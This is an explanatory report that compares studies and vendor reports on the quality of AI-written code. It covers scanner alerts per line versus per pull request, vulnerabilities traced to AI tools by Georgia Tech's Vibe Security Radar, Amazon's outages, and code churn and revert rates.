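In real projects, developers choose the tasks, reject some of the model's answers and edit others before merging the code. The finished code may therefore have fewer faults than code from controlled tests, or different kinds of faults. Comparisons of real code have produced conflicting results on whether AI makes it worse. The largest academic comparison found fewer warnings per line in AI-written code than in human-written code, and about the same number of serious ones. Companies that sell review and security tools report 1.7 to 10 times as many problems where developers use AI. The results differ largely because the academics counted flaws per line, while the companies counted them per pull request, per commit or in total.

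### Warnings per line

Mao and colleagues searched GitHub code up to the end of 2025 for comments that credit an AI tool, using 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT". Many of the 44,616 files they found were irrelevant, because a comment may mention ChatGPT only to explain that the program sends it questions. They used fixed rules, an AI classifier and some hand labelling to narrow the files down to the 19,816 AI-involved ones mentioned earlier.

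They then worked out which code each comment describes. A comment inside a function normally applies to that function, and a comment between functions applies to the next one unless it contains a word such as "above". In a manual check, the result was correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

Mao and colleagues also looked for human-written code to compare with each piece of AI-written code. For a 40-line JavaScript function credited to ChatGPT in the online shop's project, they would look for up to two JavaScript functions of 32 to 48 lines in the same project, searching the same folder first. These had to be older than the project's first commit with known AI involvement, so that they were unlikely to be unmarked AI code. They also had to come from a period when the project had reached at least 80% of its final size and was no longer growing or shrinking quickly, since rough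 early drafts would make human programmers look worse. The researchers found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units and for 7,471 whole files.

CodeQL, the static analysis tool, gave these results. The second and third rows follow from the published share of alerts in each category.

| Alerts per thousand lines | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 |
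| Unused or ineffective code | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| All other categories | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.52 |

AI-written code triggered 26% fewer alerts per line than human-written code. About 70% of the difference comes from unused or ineffective code, such as a variable that the program sets but never reads. Such code is untidy but rarely harmful. High-risk alerts were equally common in both groups. Labelling errors probably don't change the overall result much. If 13% of the code labelled as AI-written was human-written and triggered alerts at the usual human rate, the true alert rate for AI-written code would be 9.5 instead of 10.04.

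Although the overall rates of high-risk alerts were equal, AI-written code had more of them per line in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of languages in the sample and may not apply to a company that writes mostly JavaScript.

The types of weakness also differed somewhat. In AI-written code, a larger share of the alerts concerned errors that the program fails to catch, or catches and then ignores. Log injection, which models almost always fail to prevent in Veracode's tests, was also among the most common categories in AI-written code. In human-written code, a larger share of the alerts concerned resources that the program never releases, such as open files, and timing differences that can reveal information to an attacker.

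Mao and colleagues also searched for secrets, meaning passwords, keys and other credentials written directly into the code. They found fewer in AI-written code. One likely reason is that a chatbot doesn't have the developer's password and can only supply a placeholder.

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in February 2024, nearly all credited to ChatGPT. CodeQL found at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue in 861 of the 7,117 files they could analyse, or 12.1%. This is well below the 45% average failure rate in Veracode's July 2025 report, as one would expect, since Veracode chose tasks that invite a flaw and most files don't contain one.

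The 12.1% doesn't show whether AI made the code worse, because Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written code for comparison. They found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of Python files from ChatGPT and Copilot, but in only about 9% of their JavaScript files. They concluded that teams using AI for Python need stricter controls. Yet in the data from Mao and colleagues, human-written Python had more alerts per line than AI-written Python. Python's higher rate may therefore have more to do with the language, or with CodeQL's rules for it, than with AI.

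Schreiber and Tippe also counted everything below the credit comment as AI-written. In half of the files with a weakness, the first weakness was at least 43 lines below the comment, where a person may well have written the code. Their comparison of tools is even less reliable. They report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, and suggest that Copilot might be the safer choice. But their totals for Copilot, 238 weaknesses in 38,697 lines, give one per 163 lines, while their totals for ChatGPT give one per 229, which reverses the ranking.

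### Faults that a scanner misses

CodeQL can detect an unsafe database query, but it doesn't check whether a program does what it's supposed to do. If AI-written code is tidy but calculates a different discount from the one requested, CodeQL may flag nothing. AI-written code could therefore have fewer alerts than human-written code and still have more bugs.

One way to look for such bugs is to start from the fixes. Khosravani and Mockus applied their file-level version of blame tracing, in which the suspect is the last commit to the same file, to bugs that people had fixed. They then calculated:

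ratio = share of human fixes with an AI suspect ÷ AI share of all commits in the project

If an agent made 30% of a project's commits but was the suspect in only 10% of the fixes, the ratio would be 0.33. The measured ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for the coding agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding tool. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that commits by these tools came before bug fixes much less often than their share of all commits would predict.

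Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their evidence on quality. Their archive lacked between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the previous commit they could see was often not the actual previous commit. Most of the AI commits are also new, so people have had less time to discover their bugs.

The ratio can also mislead because it counts only fixes by people. Suppose agents make 30% of a project's commits and cause 30 of its 100 bugs. Agents later fix 20 of those 30 bugs, and people fix the other 80. Only 10 of the 80 human fixes, or 12.5%, would have an AI commit as the suspected cause, and the ratio would be 0.42 even though AI commits were as faulty as human ones. This could easily happen, since Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes more often than people's commits in the same projects did (55% against 42%), and some of those fixes were probably to its own code. The ratios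 are evidence against AI creating a large number of bugs that people have to fix, but they don't show that AI-written code has fewer bugs.

Developers sometimes say that AI caused a fault. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read 914 candidates and confirmed 230. They added 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations in which the user pointed out a mistake or the model apologised for one, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. They identified 87 types of fault from these sources.

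About 39% of the cases were functional errors, where the program ran but did the wrong thing. In one, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and made up the checksum that the script uses to verify the download. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. In another, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically without being asked. A static analyser would be unlikely to flag either error, because an invented checksum looks like a real one and sorting a list is legitimate.

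About a quarter of the cases were errors that stop a program from building or running, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Another 12% made the code harder to maintain, often by duplicating something the project already had. The rest involved configuration, performance, tests, documentation and the user interface.

Security is not one of the eight main categories. This may reflect the method more than the code, because developers notice a crash at once but may never notice that a search box is open to attack. Static analysis and developers' complaints therefore cover largely different faults.

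The conversations also show how many mistakes developers filter out before committing code. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong algorithm in conversations and only seven in commits. The two samples differ in size and in how people use the tools, but it makes sense that few developers commit code that plainly doesn't work. Tests of a model's first answer include many such mistakes, while studies of merged code include only those that developers didn't remove before merging.

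Neither the 230 commits nor the 87 types gives a fault rate. Commit messages rarely say who or what caused a fault, and Tufano and colleagues didn't search for fixes that blame a human colleague. In the interviews, eight of the 20 participants thought many AI faults resembled human ones, but nearly all participants had seen bugs that seemed specific to AI. Nineteen said the tools produce subtle errors that are hard to spot by reading the code.

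### Flaws per pull request, per commit and per developer

A comparison can favour either side depending on what it divides by. Suppose two developers work for the same week, one with AI and one without, and a scanner checks everything they merge:

| | With AI | Without AI | With AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Lines written | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 10 | 5 | 2 |
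| Alerts per thousand lines | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Alerts per pull request | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Alerts per developer | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |

The AI-written code has 17% fewer alerts per line but 67% more per pull request, and the developer using AI produces more than three times as many in total. The per-line figure measures the quality of the code, the per-pull-request figure measures how many alerts a reviewer faces in each pull request, and the total matters most to whoever has to fix the flaws.

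CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, 1.7 times the other group's 6.45. These issues range from security flaws to naming and formatting, so they cover much more than CodeQL's alerts. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing pull requests, and the post ends by recommending it.

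CodeRabbit doesn't adjust for the length of pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared a small sample of OpenHands commits with human commits from the same projects, and the typical AI commit added 52 lines, while the typical human commit added 28. If CodeRabbit's AI pull requests were longer by the same factor, they would have about 10% fewer issues per line than the human ones. A few very bad pull requests may also have raised the AI average, since CodeRabbit found many more of them in the AI group.

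Length probably can't explain every difference, though. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, and some security problems were up to 2.74 times as common. AI pull requests would have to be about three times as long to account for those differences.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 3.2% of commits with Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate.

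The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. A rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, and a year's average can't be higher than the rate in its worst month. December accounts for more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits. Even if every other month had matched August's rate, the average would be about 26 per 1,000, twice the human rate of 13. The true average was probably lower.

GitGuardian links the improvement to the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. But it also found that Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits from April onwards, and that the lengths had evened out by the end of the year. Per line, then, Claude Code leaked roughly 1.2 times as many secrets as people did in August and about as many in December. Shorter commits could account for most of the fall. (Elsewhere the report says that Claude Code's commits remained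 longer, in which case its December rate per line was below the human one.)

Commit length doesn't explain why Mao and colleagues found fewer secrets in AI-written code. They examined functions and source files, mostly from chatbots, while GitGuardian scanned entire commits, including the settings files where keys often end up. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in the settings files that connect AI models to outside tools. A coding agent can also read a developer's real keys and copy them into a commit, which a chatbot can't do unless somebody pastes them in. GitGuardian points out, though, that a person usually decides what to commit.

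The most dramatic claim comes from Apiiro, which sells application-security software. In *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, Apiiro product manager Nussbaum (2025) writes that teams using AI assistants produced ten times as many security findings as others. Nussbaum recommends that every company with an AI coding assistant also adopt an AI security agent, which Apiiro sells.

The post uses "10×" to compare teams with and without AI, and also to compare December 2024 with June 2025, when AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 findings a month. Findings could increase tenfold between those months at the same rate of flaws if developers produced ten times as much AI-written code in June as in December. Nussbaum doesn't give the number of lines for either month.

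The comparison between teams has a similar problem. Developers with AI made three to four times as many commits, so ten times the findings would be only about three times as many per commit. But their pull requests fell by nearly a third, so there would be about 15 times as many findings per pull request. The findings also include vulnerable open-source components and cloud settings, so some aren't flaws in code that AI wrote.

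Apiiro's data seem to come from very few companies. Nussbaum refers to "Fortune 50 enterprises", but SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 code repositories. Across that many repositories, 10,000 findings a month is about one for every six.

The published categories also don't add up to a tenfold rise. Nussbaum reports that flaws allowing users to gain extra privileges rose by 322% (to 4.2 times as many) and design flaws by 153% (to 2.5 times as many), while logic bugs fell by more than 60%. For the total to rise tenfold, other categories must have grown more than tenfold, and the post mentions none that did. Apiiro's drop in logic bugs also contradicts CodeRabbit's finding of 75% more logic and correctness problems in AI pull requests. Until Apiiro publishes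 its counts and method, the tenfold figure is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

### Whose code each comparison includes

Even with the same denominator, these comparisons would probably give different answers, because they cover different developers and different work. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually conscientious, or students following a course's rules. Mao and colleagues also found that commits with AI-involved code were less likely than human ones to fall in the 30 days before a release (62% against 69%). If developers don't use AI for their riskiest changes, AI-written code will look safer than if they used AI for everything.

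The matching also leaves out projects that used AI from the start, because they have no earlier human-written code to compare with. About 24% of the AI-written files had no match, for this or other reasons. Early adoption is common among users of some agents. Of the 28 projects using OpenHands that Khosravani and Mockus checked, 19 had adopted it within 30 days of starting. Somebody who builds a whole application with an agent may never read the code, and the comparison by Mao and colleagues provides little evidence about how defective such code is.

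Some of the 26% difference in alerts might also come from the human baseline being older, since many code editors now flag unused variables as people type.

CodeRabbit acknowledges that it can't guarantee its human group was free of AI. Any unmarked AI code in that group would shrink the measured difference, so it doesn't help explain the high figure. If 20% of the supposedly human pull requests were really AI-written and had as many issues as the marked ones, the true ratio would be about 2 instead of 1.7.

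Despite their disagreements, several of the sources suggest that error handling is a weakness of AI-written code. In the study by Mao and colleagues, poor error handling made up a larger share of the alerts in AI-written code than in human-written code, and CodeRabbit found nearly twice as many such problems in AI pull requests. Among the faults that Tufano and colleagues collected, 44 involved a failure to handle unusual cases, such as missing data. Because these sources used different methods and code, this finding is better supported than any claim about the overall number of flaws.

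All of these comparisons use code from 2025 or earlier, and the two academic studies based on comments mostly examine code from ChatGPT. Agents now write much more of the code, and current models do better in security tests, so the ratios may have changed in either direction.

The best available estimate is that AI-written and human-written lines have about the same rate of high-risk alerts in code that developers chose to keep in established projects. The total number of alerts can still rise if developers write more code. At the rates Mao and colleagues measured, a developer who switched entirely to AI could write 35% more code before total alerts increased, but only about 1% more before high-risk alerts did. Demirer and colleagues estimated that autocomplete alone more than tripled the number of lines a developer changed, so a company could have many more serious flaws to find even if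 code quality stayed the same.

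## How many disclosed vulnerabilities and outages have been traced to AI-written code?

By 24 March 2026, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had traced 78 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to AI-written code. There seems to be no comparable count for later months. A disclosed vulnerability is stronger evidence of a real fault than a scanner alert, because somebody has described the flaw and often fixed it. Most of the comparisons so far count scanner alerts, which often point to code that is untidy but harmless. There is no count of outages traced to AI-written code, only a few cases, some with disputed causes.

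### From an advisory back to an AI tool

The 78 cases come from *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker that Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab started in May 2025. It works backwards from advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects.

One listed case, CVE-2026-22171, is a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents. OpenClaw can download attachments from Feishu, a workplace chat app that identifies each attachment by a key. The program inserted this key into the path of a temporary file without checking it. An attacker who controlled the key could include `../`, which means "go up one folder", to write files outside the temporary folder. This flaw, called path traversal, is a form of the path manipulation that Veracode left out of its tests.

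The Vibe Security Radar processes a case like this in five main steps:

1. **Advisory.** The software loads advisories in bulk from public databases. The one for this flaw covers OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.19.
2. **Fixing commit.** It looks for the commit that repaired the flaw, first through links in the databases and then by searching GitHub. If it finds none, the case ends here.
3. **Blame tracing.** An AI model picks out the files in the fix that matter for security, which here should include `media.ts`, the file named in the advisory. The software then finds the earlier commits behind the repaired lines. If a squash merge combined several commits, it tries to recover the originals from GitHub.
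4. **Tool signature.** It checks those earlier commits for co-author lines, bot email addresses and other marks of about 40 AI tools. In this case it found Claude Code's.
5. **Causation.** An AI model studies the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the marked commit caused it. For CVE-2026-22171, it had to decide whether that commit had introduced the unchecked key or had merely touched the same code. The listing credits GPT-5.4 with the check.

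The last step deals with the problem in the online shop's history, where basic blame tracing attributed a person's mistake to an agent that had only changed the code's spacing.

The checking can still go wrong. According to the project's code page, a first screening by an AI model has a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases it passes are mistakes. A second model then checks each remaining case, using up to 50 commands to search the project's history. The test is whether AI-authored code "helped cause" the vulnerability, which is looser than whether AI wrote the faulty line. A commit that lists Claude Code as co-author may also contain human-written code.

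A person's signature can also be mistaken for an AI agent's. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of agents in the commits that GitHub's security advisories cite. They discarded 29 of 498 advisories because the co-author named Devin was a person, not the coding agent. Checking whether a commit caused the flaw might not catch this error, since the human Devin may have introduced the flaw.

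### The counts for early 2026

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the Radar found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives the same March figure as of March 20, so the full month's total was probably higher. On that date, the Radar had 74 cases from 43,849 advisories. Four days later it had 78 from 46,831, and its public coverage stops there.

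The cases vary a lot. One critical flaw let ordinary Discord users steal all of an application's secrets through a drop-down menu. Another flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, requires an attacker to have physical access to the device. The Radar rates 43 of the 78 cases (55%) as critical or high severity. Segal and colleagues found that about 50% of other GitHub advisories had those ratings, in a comparison group mostly from 2026. With only 78 cases, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that AI-linked vulnerabilities are unusually severe.

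### Why 78 is a minimum

The 78 AI-linked advisories are 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 that had a fix the Radar could use. They are 0.17% of all 46,831 advisories, but that figure doesn't measure AI's share of all vulnerabilities, because the Radar couldn't trace the 76% of advisories without a usable fix. It also can't trace many vulnerabilities in closed-source products, because their code isn't public.

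The Radar's count of 74 AI-caused vulnerabilities out of some 50,000 is too low, because it treats a commit without an AI signature as having no AI involvement. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio. Zhao said that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of the vulnerabilities, its code would have to be "orders of magnitude" safer than human-written code, which Zhao doesn't find credible.

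Zhao is right about the ratio, but the gap shrinks when only advisories with a usable fix are counted. A share of 4% is about 27 times the 0.15% that Zhao's numbers give, but only about six times the 0.7% for those advisories. The figures also describe code of different ages. The 4% refers to new commits in early 2026, while a vulnerability disclosed then may have entered the code years earlier, when coding agents hardly existed. This age difference could account for much of the remaining gap, even if AI-written and human-written code were equally safe.

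Zhao's team estimates that the true number is five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The estimate rests on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories in March 2026 and, according to Zhao, relies heavily on "vibe coding" (letting AI write the code and barely reading it). Its developers had removed most of the AI tools' traces, so the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI had caused all 300, the Radar would have missed about 14 out of every 15.

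Missing fixes explain little of the shortfall in OpenClaw. A later audit, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), found the fixing commit for 472 (78%) of the 602 OpenClaw advisories published by 15 May. The rest of the shortfall must come mainly from missing traces and from flaws that people wrote, but nobody knows how many of each.

A factor of five to ten is plausible for open-source software as a whole, but it is an educated guess. If advisories without a usable fix involved AI as often as the others, including them would raise the count about fourfold (1 ÷ 0.24), and accounting for stripped traces would raise it further. But OpenClaw is an extreme case, and most older projects contain far less AI-written code. The team plans to identify AI-written code by its style instead of relying on signatures. That could find many more cases, but it would also introduce the classifier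 errors described earlier.

### Why Claude Code tops the list

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March. GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether one each. Zhao says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature". Users can remove that signature, and Copilot's inline suggestions leave none.

Suppose two tools each cause 100 vulnerabilities, and one signs 90% of its commits while the other signs 5%. The Radar could find at most 90 cases for the first and five for the second. If it found all of them, the first would look 18 times worse. OpenAI's Codex has no cases in the March list, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its code, since most of its changes arrive through squashed pull requests that leave no sign of Codex in the commit.

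Security fixes offer a rough check on Zhao's explanation. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories whose cited commits directly credited an AI tool, and Claude appeared in 68% of them. Claude's share of the Radar's March cases was 77%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If Claude Code wrote unusually vulnerable code, its share of the flaws should be clearly larger than its share of the fixes, but the gap is within that margin. This fits Zhao's explanation, though the evidence is weak because the two datasets cover different periods. Ranking AI tools by these counts would mostly measure how openly they mark their work, and would give their makers a reason to remove the marks.

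### More disclosures do not have to mean worse code

The rise from 6 cases in January to 35 in March looks alarming, but several things besides code quality affect the count:

AI-linked cases = AI-written lines × vulnerabilities per line × share disclosed × share traceable

The count of disclosed vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code can rise with no change in vulnerabilities per line. For example, it would rise sixfold (2 × 2 × 1.5) if the amount of AI-written code doubled, the share of its vulnerabilities that people found and disclosed also doubled, and the share of those that could be traced to AI rose by half. These numbers are hypothetical, but all three factors probably did increase. Vulnerabilities also take time to find, so the count would keep growing for a while even if developers stopped adding AI-written code.

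The Radar's method also changed. According to its project notes, a single AI investigator replaced a system in which three models voted. If the team didn't recheck the older cases, some of the difference between months could come from the new method.

OpenClaw alone supplied about 40% of the Radar's 50 cases for February and March 2026. It received its first advisory on 31 January, so nearly all of its 20 or so confirmed cases must fall in those two months. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories by 15 April, and links the last wave of 247 to a maturing disclosure process and a wider group of researchers. OpenClaw's code may well have been poor, but the pace of disclosure also depended on how many people were looking for flaws.

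AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, quotes an account of Claude Opus 4.6 finding high-severity vulnerabilities in some of the most thoroughly tested open codebases, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. People must have written the decades-old ones, since no AI model could write such code at the time. By finding more vulnerabilities in human-written code, AI can lower the AI-written share of disclosed vulnerabilities even while the number of AI-linked cases rises.

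Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group figures reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The group's own report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI finding vulnerabilities and how much from AI writing them. CVE records have no standard label for either, and cloud companies often fix what AI finds in their own services without requesting a CVE.

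GitHub's database shows a similar surge. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories between January and late September 2026, compared with at most 3,693 in any full year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw accounts for only 629 of them, or 6%, so most of the growth came from other projects. From May, however, GitHub's reviewers fell behind and worked through the backlog in bursts, so monthly counts of reviewed advisories since then partly reflect when GitHub reviewed them.

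AI tools also appear increasingly often in vulnerability fixes. Among advisories published in 2025, 1% cited a commit with some sign of an AI agent. In each month from July to September 2026, the share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. These signs come mostly from fixes, so the shares don't measure how many vulnerabilities AI caused and can't be used to extend the Radar's series.

Google's researchers observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. At that rate, the expected number of exploited cases among the Radar's 78 is about 0.2. The total number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of two thirds in the monthly rate. But the researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into working attacks more quickly, which would increase the harm from both old and new code, whoever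 wrote it.

### Outages at Amazon

An outage can be costly without involving any vulnerability, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to trace its cause. In the best-known case, Amazon's retail site failed for almost six hours in early March 2026, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, this was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week.

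The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Roytburg adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025 and that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

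Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let one person's error spread further than it should have. The AI tool's bad advice seems to have contributed, but the weak safeguard may have mattered more. Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI, but internal documents obtained by CNBC, which Roytburg cites, mention adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

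The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A change that a person types after reading an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. Amazon's reply also covers incidents from about a week, whereas the note described several months. Neither document establishes whether AI-written code contributed to the earlier outages.

### What single cases can show

Those four incidents are too few to show whether AI makes outages more likely, even with a full account of each. If engineers used AI for half of all changes and it had no effect on the risk, there would still be a 6% chance (0.5^4) that all four incidents involved AI and a 31% chance that at most one did. Amazon's count of one is therefore unremarkable, and a count of four would have been at most weak evidence that AI raises the risk.

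Comparing the failure rates of changes made with and without AI requires the number of changes as well as the number of failures. If 800 of 1,000 changes used AI and eight of the ten resulting outages followed those changes, the failure rate would be 1% with or without AI. A newspaper could still truthfully report that AI-assisted changes preceded 80% of the outages. After an incident in February, before the retail outages, Amazon said it saw no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Amazon is in a position to know, but it sells such tools and gave no figures, so its statement doesn't settle the question.

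Single cases are more useful for finding gaps in safeguards. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The release included a source map, a file developers use to reconstruct the original code from the compressed version customers receive. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes Claude Code as largely vibe-coded and traces the leak to a misconfigured packaging rule, a setting that controls which files go into a release. Existing code scanners and secret scanners didn't cover this type of mistake.

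AI wrote most of Claude Code, but it may not have written the faulty rule, and people made packaging mistakes long before AI tools existed. Before every release, a company can check for the kind of mistake that caused the leak, whoever wrote the code.

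## Is AI-written code rewritten or undone more often?

Most faulty code never leads to a disclosed vulnerability or a publicised outage, because a developer notices the problem and rewrites the code. Researchers therefore also measure how much new code people change or remove after merging it. They don't need to know what was wrong with the code, but their count includes code that had no faults.

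### How to calculate churn

Churn depends on a time window, such as the two weeks that GitClear uses:

churn = new lines changed or deleted within the window ÷ all new lines

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 lines for the online shop's surname search, and a developer writes 100 lines for a stock report. Someone changes four of the agent's lines on day 3 to fix the O'Brien crash, reformats four others on day 10, and changes 12 more on day 25 to add a postcode search. On day 60 they delete 30 lines of a trial feature that the staff didn't like. The stock report loses ten lines to a bug fix on day 2, and small improvements change four lines on day 12, two on day 20 and four on day 80.

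| Churn after | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname search (agent) | 4% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| Stock report (person) | 10% | 14% | 16% | 20% |

The agent's code looks more stable than the developer's over 7 or 14 days and less stable over 30 or 90. Neither result is strong evidence about quality. Bug fixes account for four of the agent's 50 changed lines and ten of the developer's 20. The trial feature accounts for more than half of the agent's churn, and the shop may have tried it only because an agent could build it in an afternoon. Low churn can also be misleading, since people may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it.

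Most rewriting in real projects doesn't fix defects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used AI models to classify the commits that later changed merged code. After correcting for labelling errors, it estimated that 23% to 26% of these commits fixed defects, with no clear difference between code from agents and code from people. Nearly a fifth of line edits changed only the spacing.

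Measured churn also depends on when counting starts. GitClear counts from when a line is written, and Rahman and colleagues count from the merge. If a developer commits an agent's draft and spends three days improving it before the merge, those edits count as churn only under GitClear's definition.

### Follow-up after a week and after three months

Mao and colleagues followed commits containing AI-involved code and matched human commits for 7, 30 and 90 days. The two groups differed little after a week. After 30 and 90 days, the AI-involved commits had been edited more often and by more people, and were slightly more likely to have a follow-up commit with a word such as "fix" in its message. The averages were low, which suggests that only a minority of commits needed repeated attention. A second developer first changed AI-involved code after about 28 days, compared with 11 days for human-written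 code.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of human commits. Mao and colleagues took them from periods when a project's size was steady, but set no such condition for the AI-involved commits. Projects usually get more edits while they are growing, so the AI-involved code may have had more follow-up edits partly because of when it was added.

*Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper by Rahman and colleagues, found almost the opposite pattern. They followed 648,959 lines from pull requests merged in 215 open-source projects, nearly all in 2025, until the end of that year. These are the shares of lines that had been changed or deleted, with every pull request given equal weight:

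| Author | Within 14 days | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |

Within the same project, developers changed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines for the first two weeks. After 90 days, the rate was 35% lower for agents' lines. But most pull requests from the four tools in the first row were from June and July, while the typical human one was from April, so the later periods cover different months for the two groups. When Rahman and colleagues compared these tools' code only with human code merged in the same project and month, the difference almost disappeared, although few projects had enough of both for a precise estimate.

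The two studies may disagree because Mao and colleagues counted follow-up activity around a commit, mostly for code from chatbots, while Rahman and colleagues tracked individual lines from agents. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28% of the agents' lines but 84% of the files the agents had worked on. A file can therefore receive many edits while most of its AI-written lines stay the same.

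### One dataset, 88 analyses

Churn can depend heavily on whether every line or every pull request counts equally. Rahman and colleagues give the example of one pull request that adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others that add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Churn is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does. In their actual data, agents' code lasted significantly longer than human code only when every pull request counted equally. Including third-party and automatically generated files raised the share of human lines modified from 30% to 50%, because projects often replace such files in bulk.

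Rahman and colleagues later analysed the same data in 88 ways, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four tools combined. Of the analyses of the four tools, 24 showed that their code lasted longer than human code, 19 showed no significant difference, and one showed that it was changed sooner. Most of this advantage came from Copilot.

For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses found no significant difference. Of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects, three found that developers changed Devin's code sooner when the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. That number rose to 15 when they treated every line as independent evidence. The allowance is necessary because a single commit can rewrite thousands of lines. One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so treating those lines as independent would greatly exaggerate how much is known about Devin.

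The method used to label bug fixes can also reverse a result. Xia and Miller found that agents' code was changed to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate than human code. Rahman and colleagues approximated their method on new data and found that the rate for agents' code was 32% lower when keywords identified the fixes and 37% higher when AI models did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Results also vary widely between projects. In one project, people or agents modified 17% of the lines written by the four tools and 93% of the lines written by humans. In another, they modified 73% of the tools' lines and 1% of the human lines. A company would learn more about whether its AI-written code lasts by comparing it with human code in the same project than by looking at any published average.

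### Revert rates

A revert undoes a whole change, so it is a clearer sign of trouble than an edited line. Khosravani and Mockus compared the share of commits that people later reverted for three AI tools and for human developers in the same projects:

| Tool | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

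Per 1,000 commits, Claude Code had about five fewer reverts than people, Aider about seven fewer, and OpenHands three to four more. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' higher rate may reflect its use in new projects, where developers experiment more.

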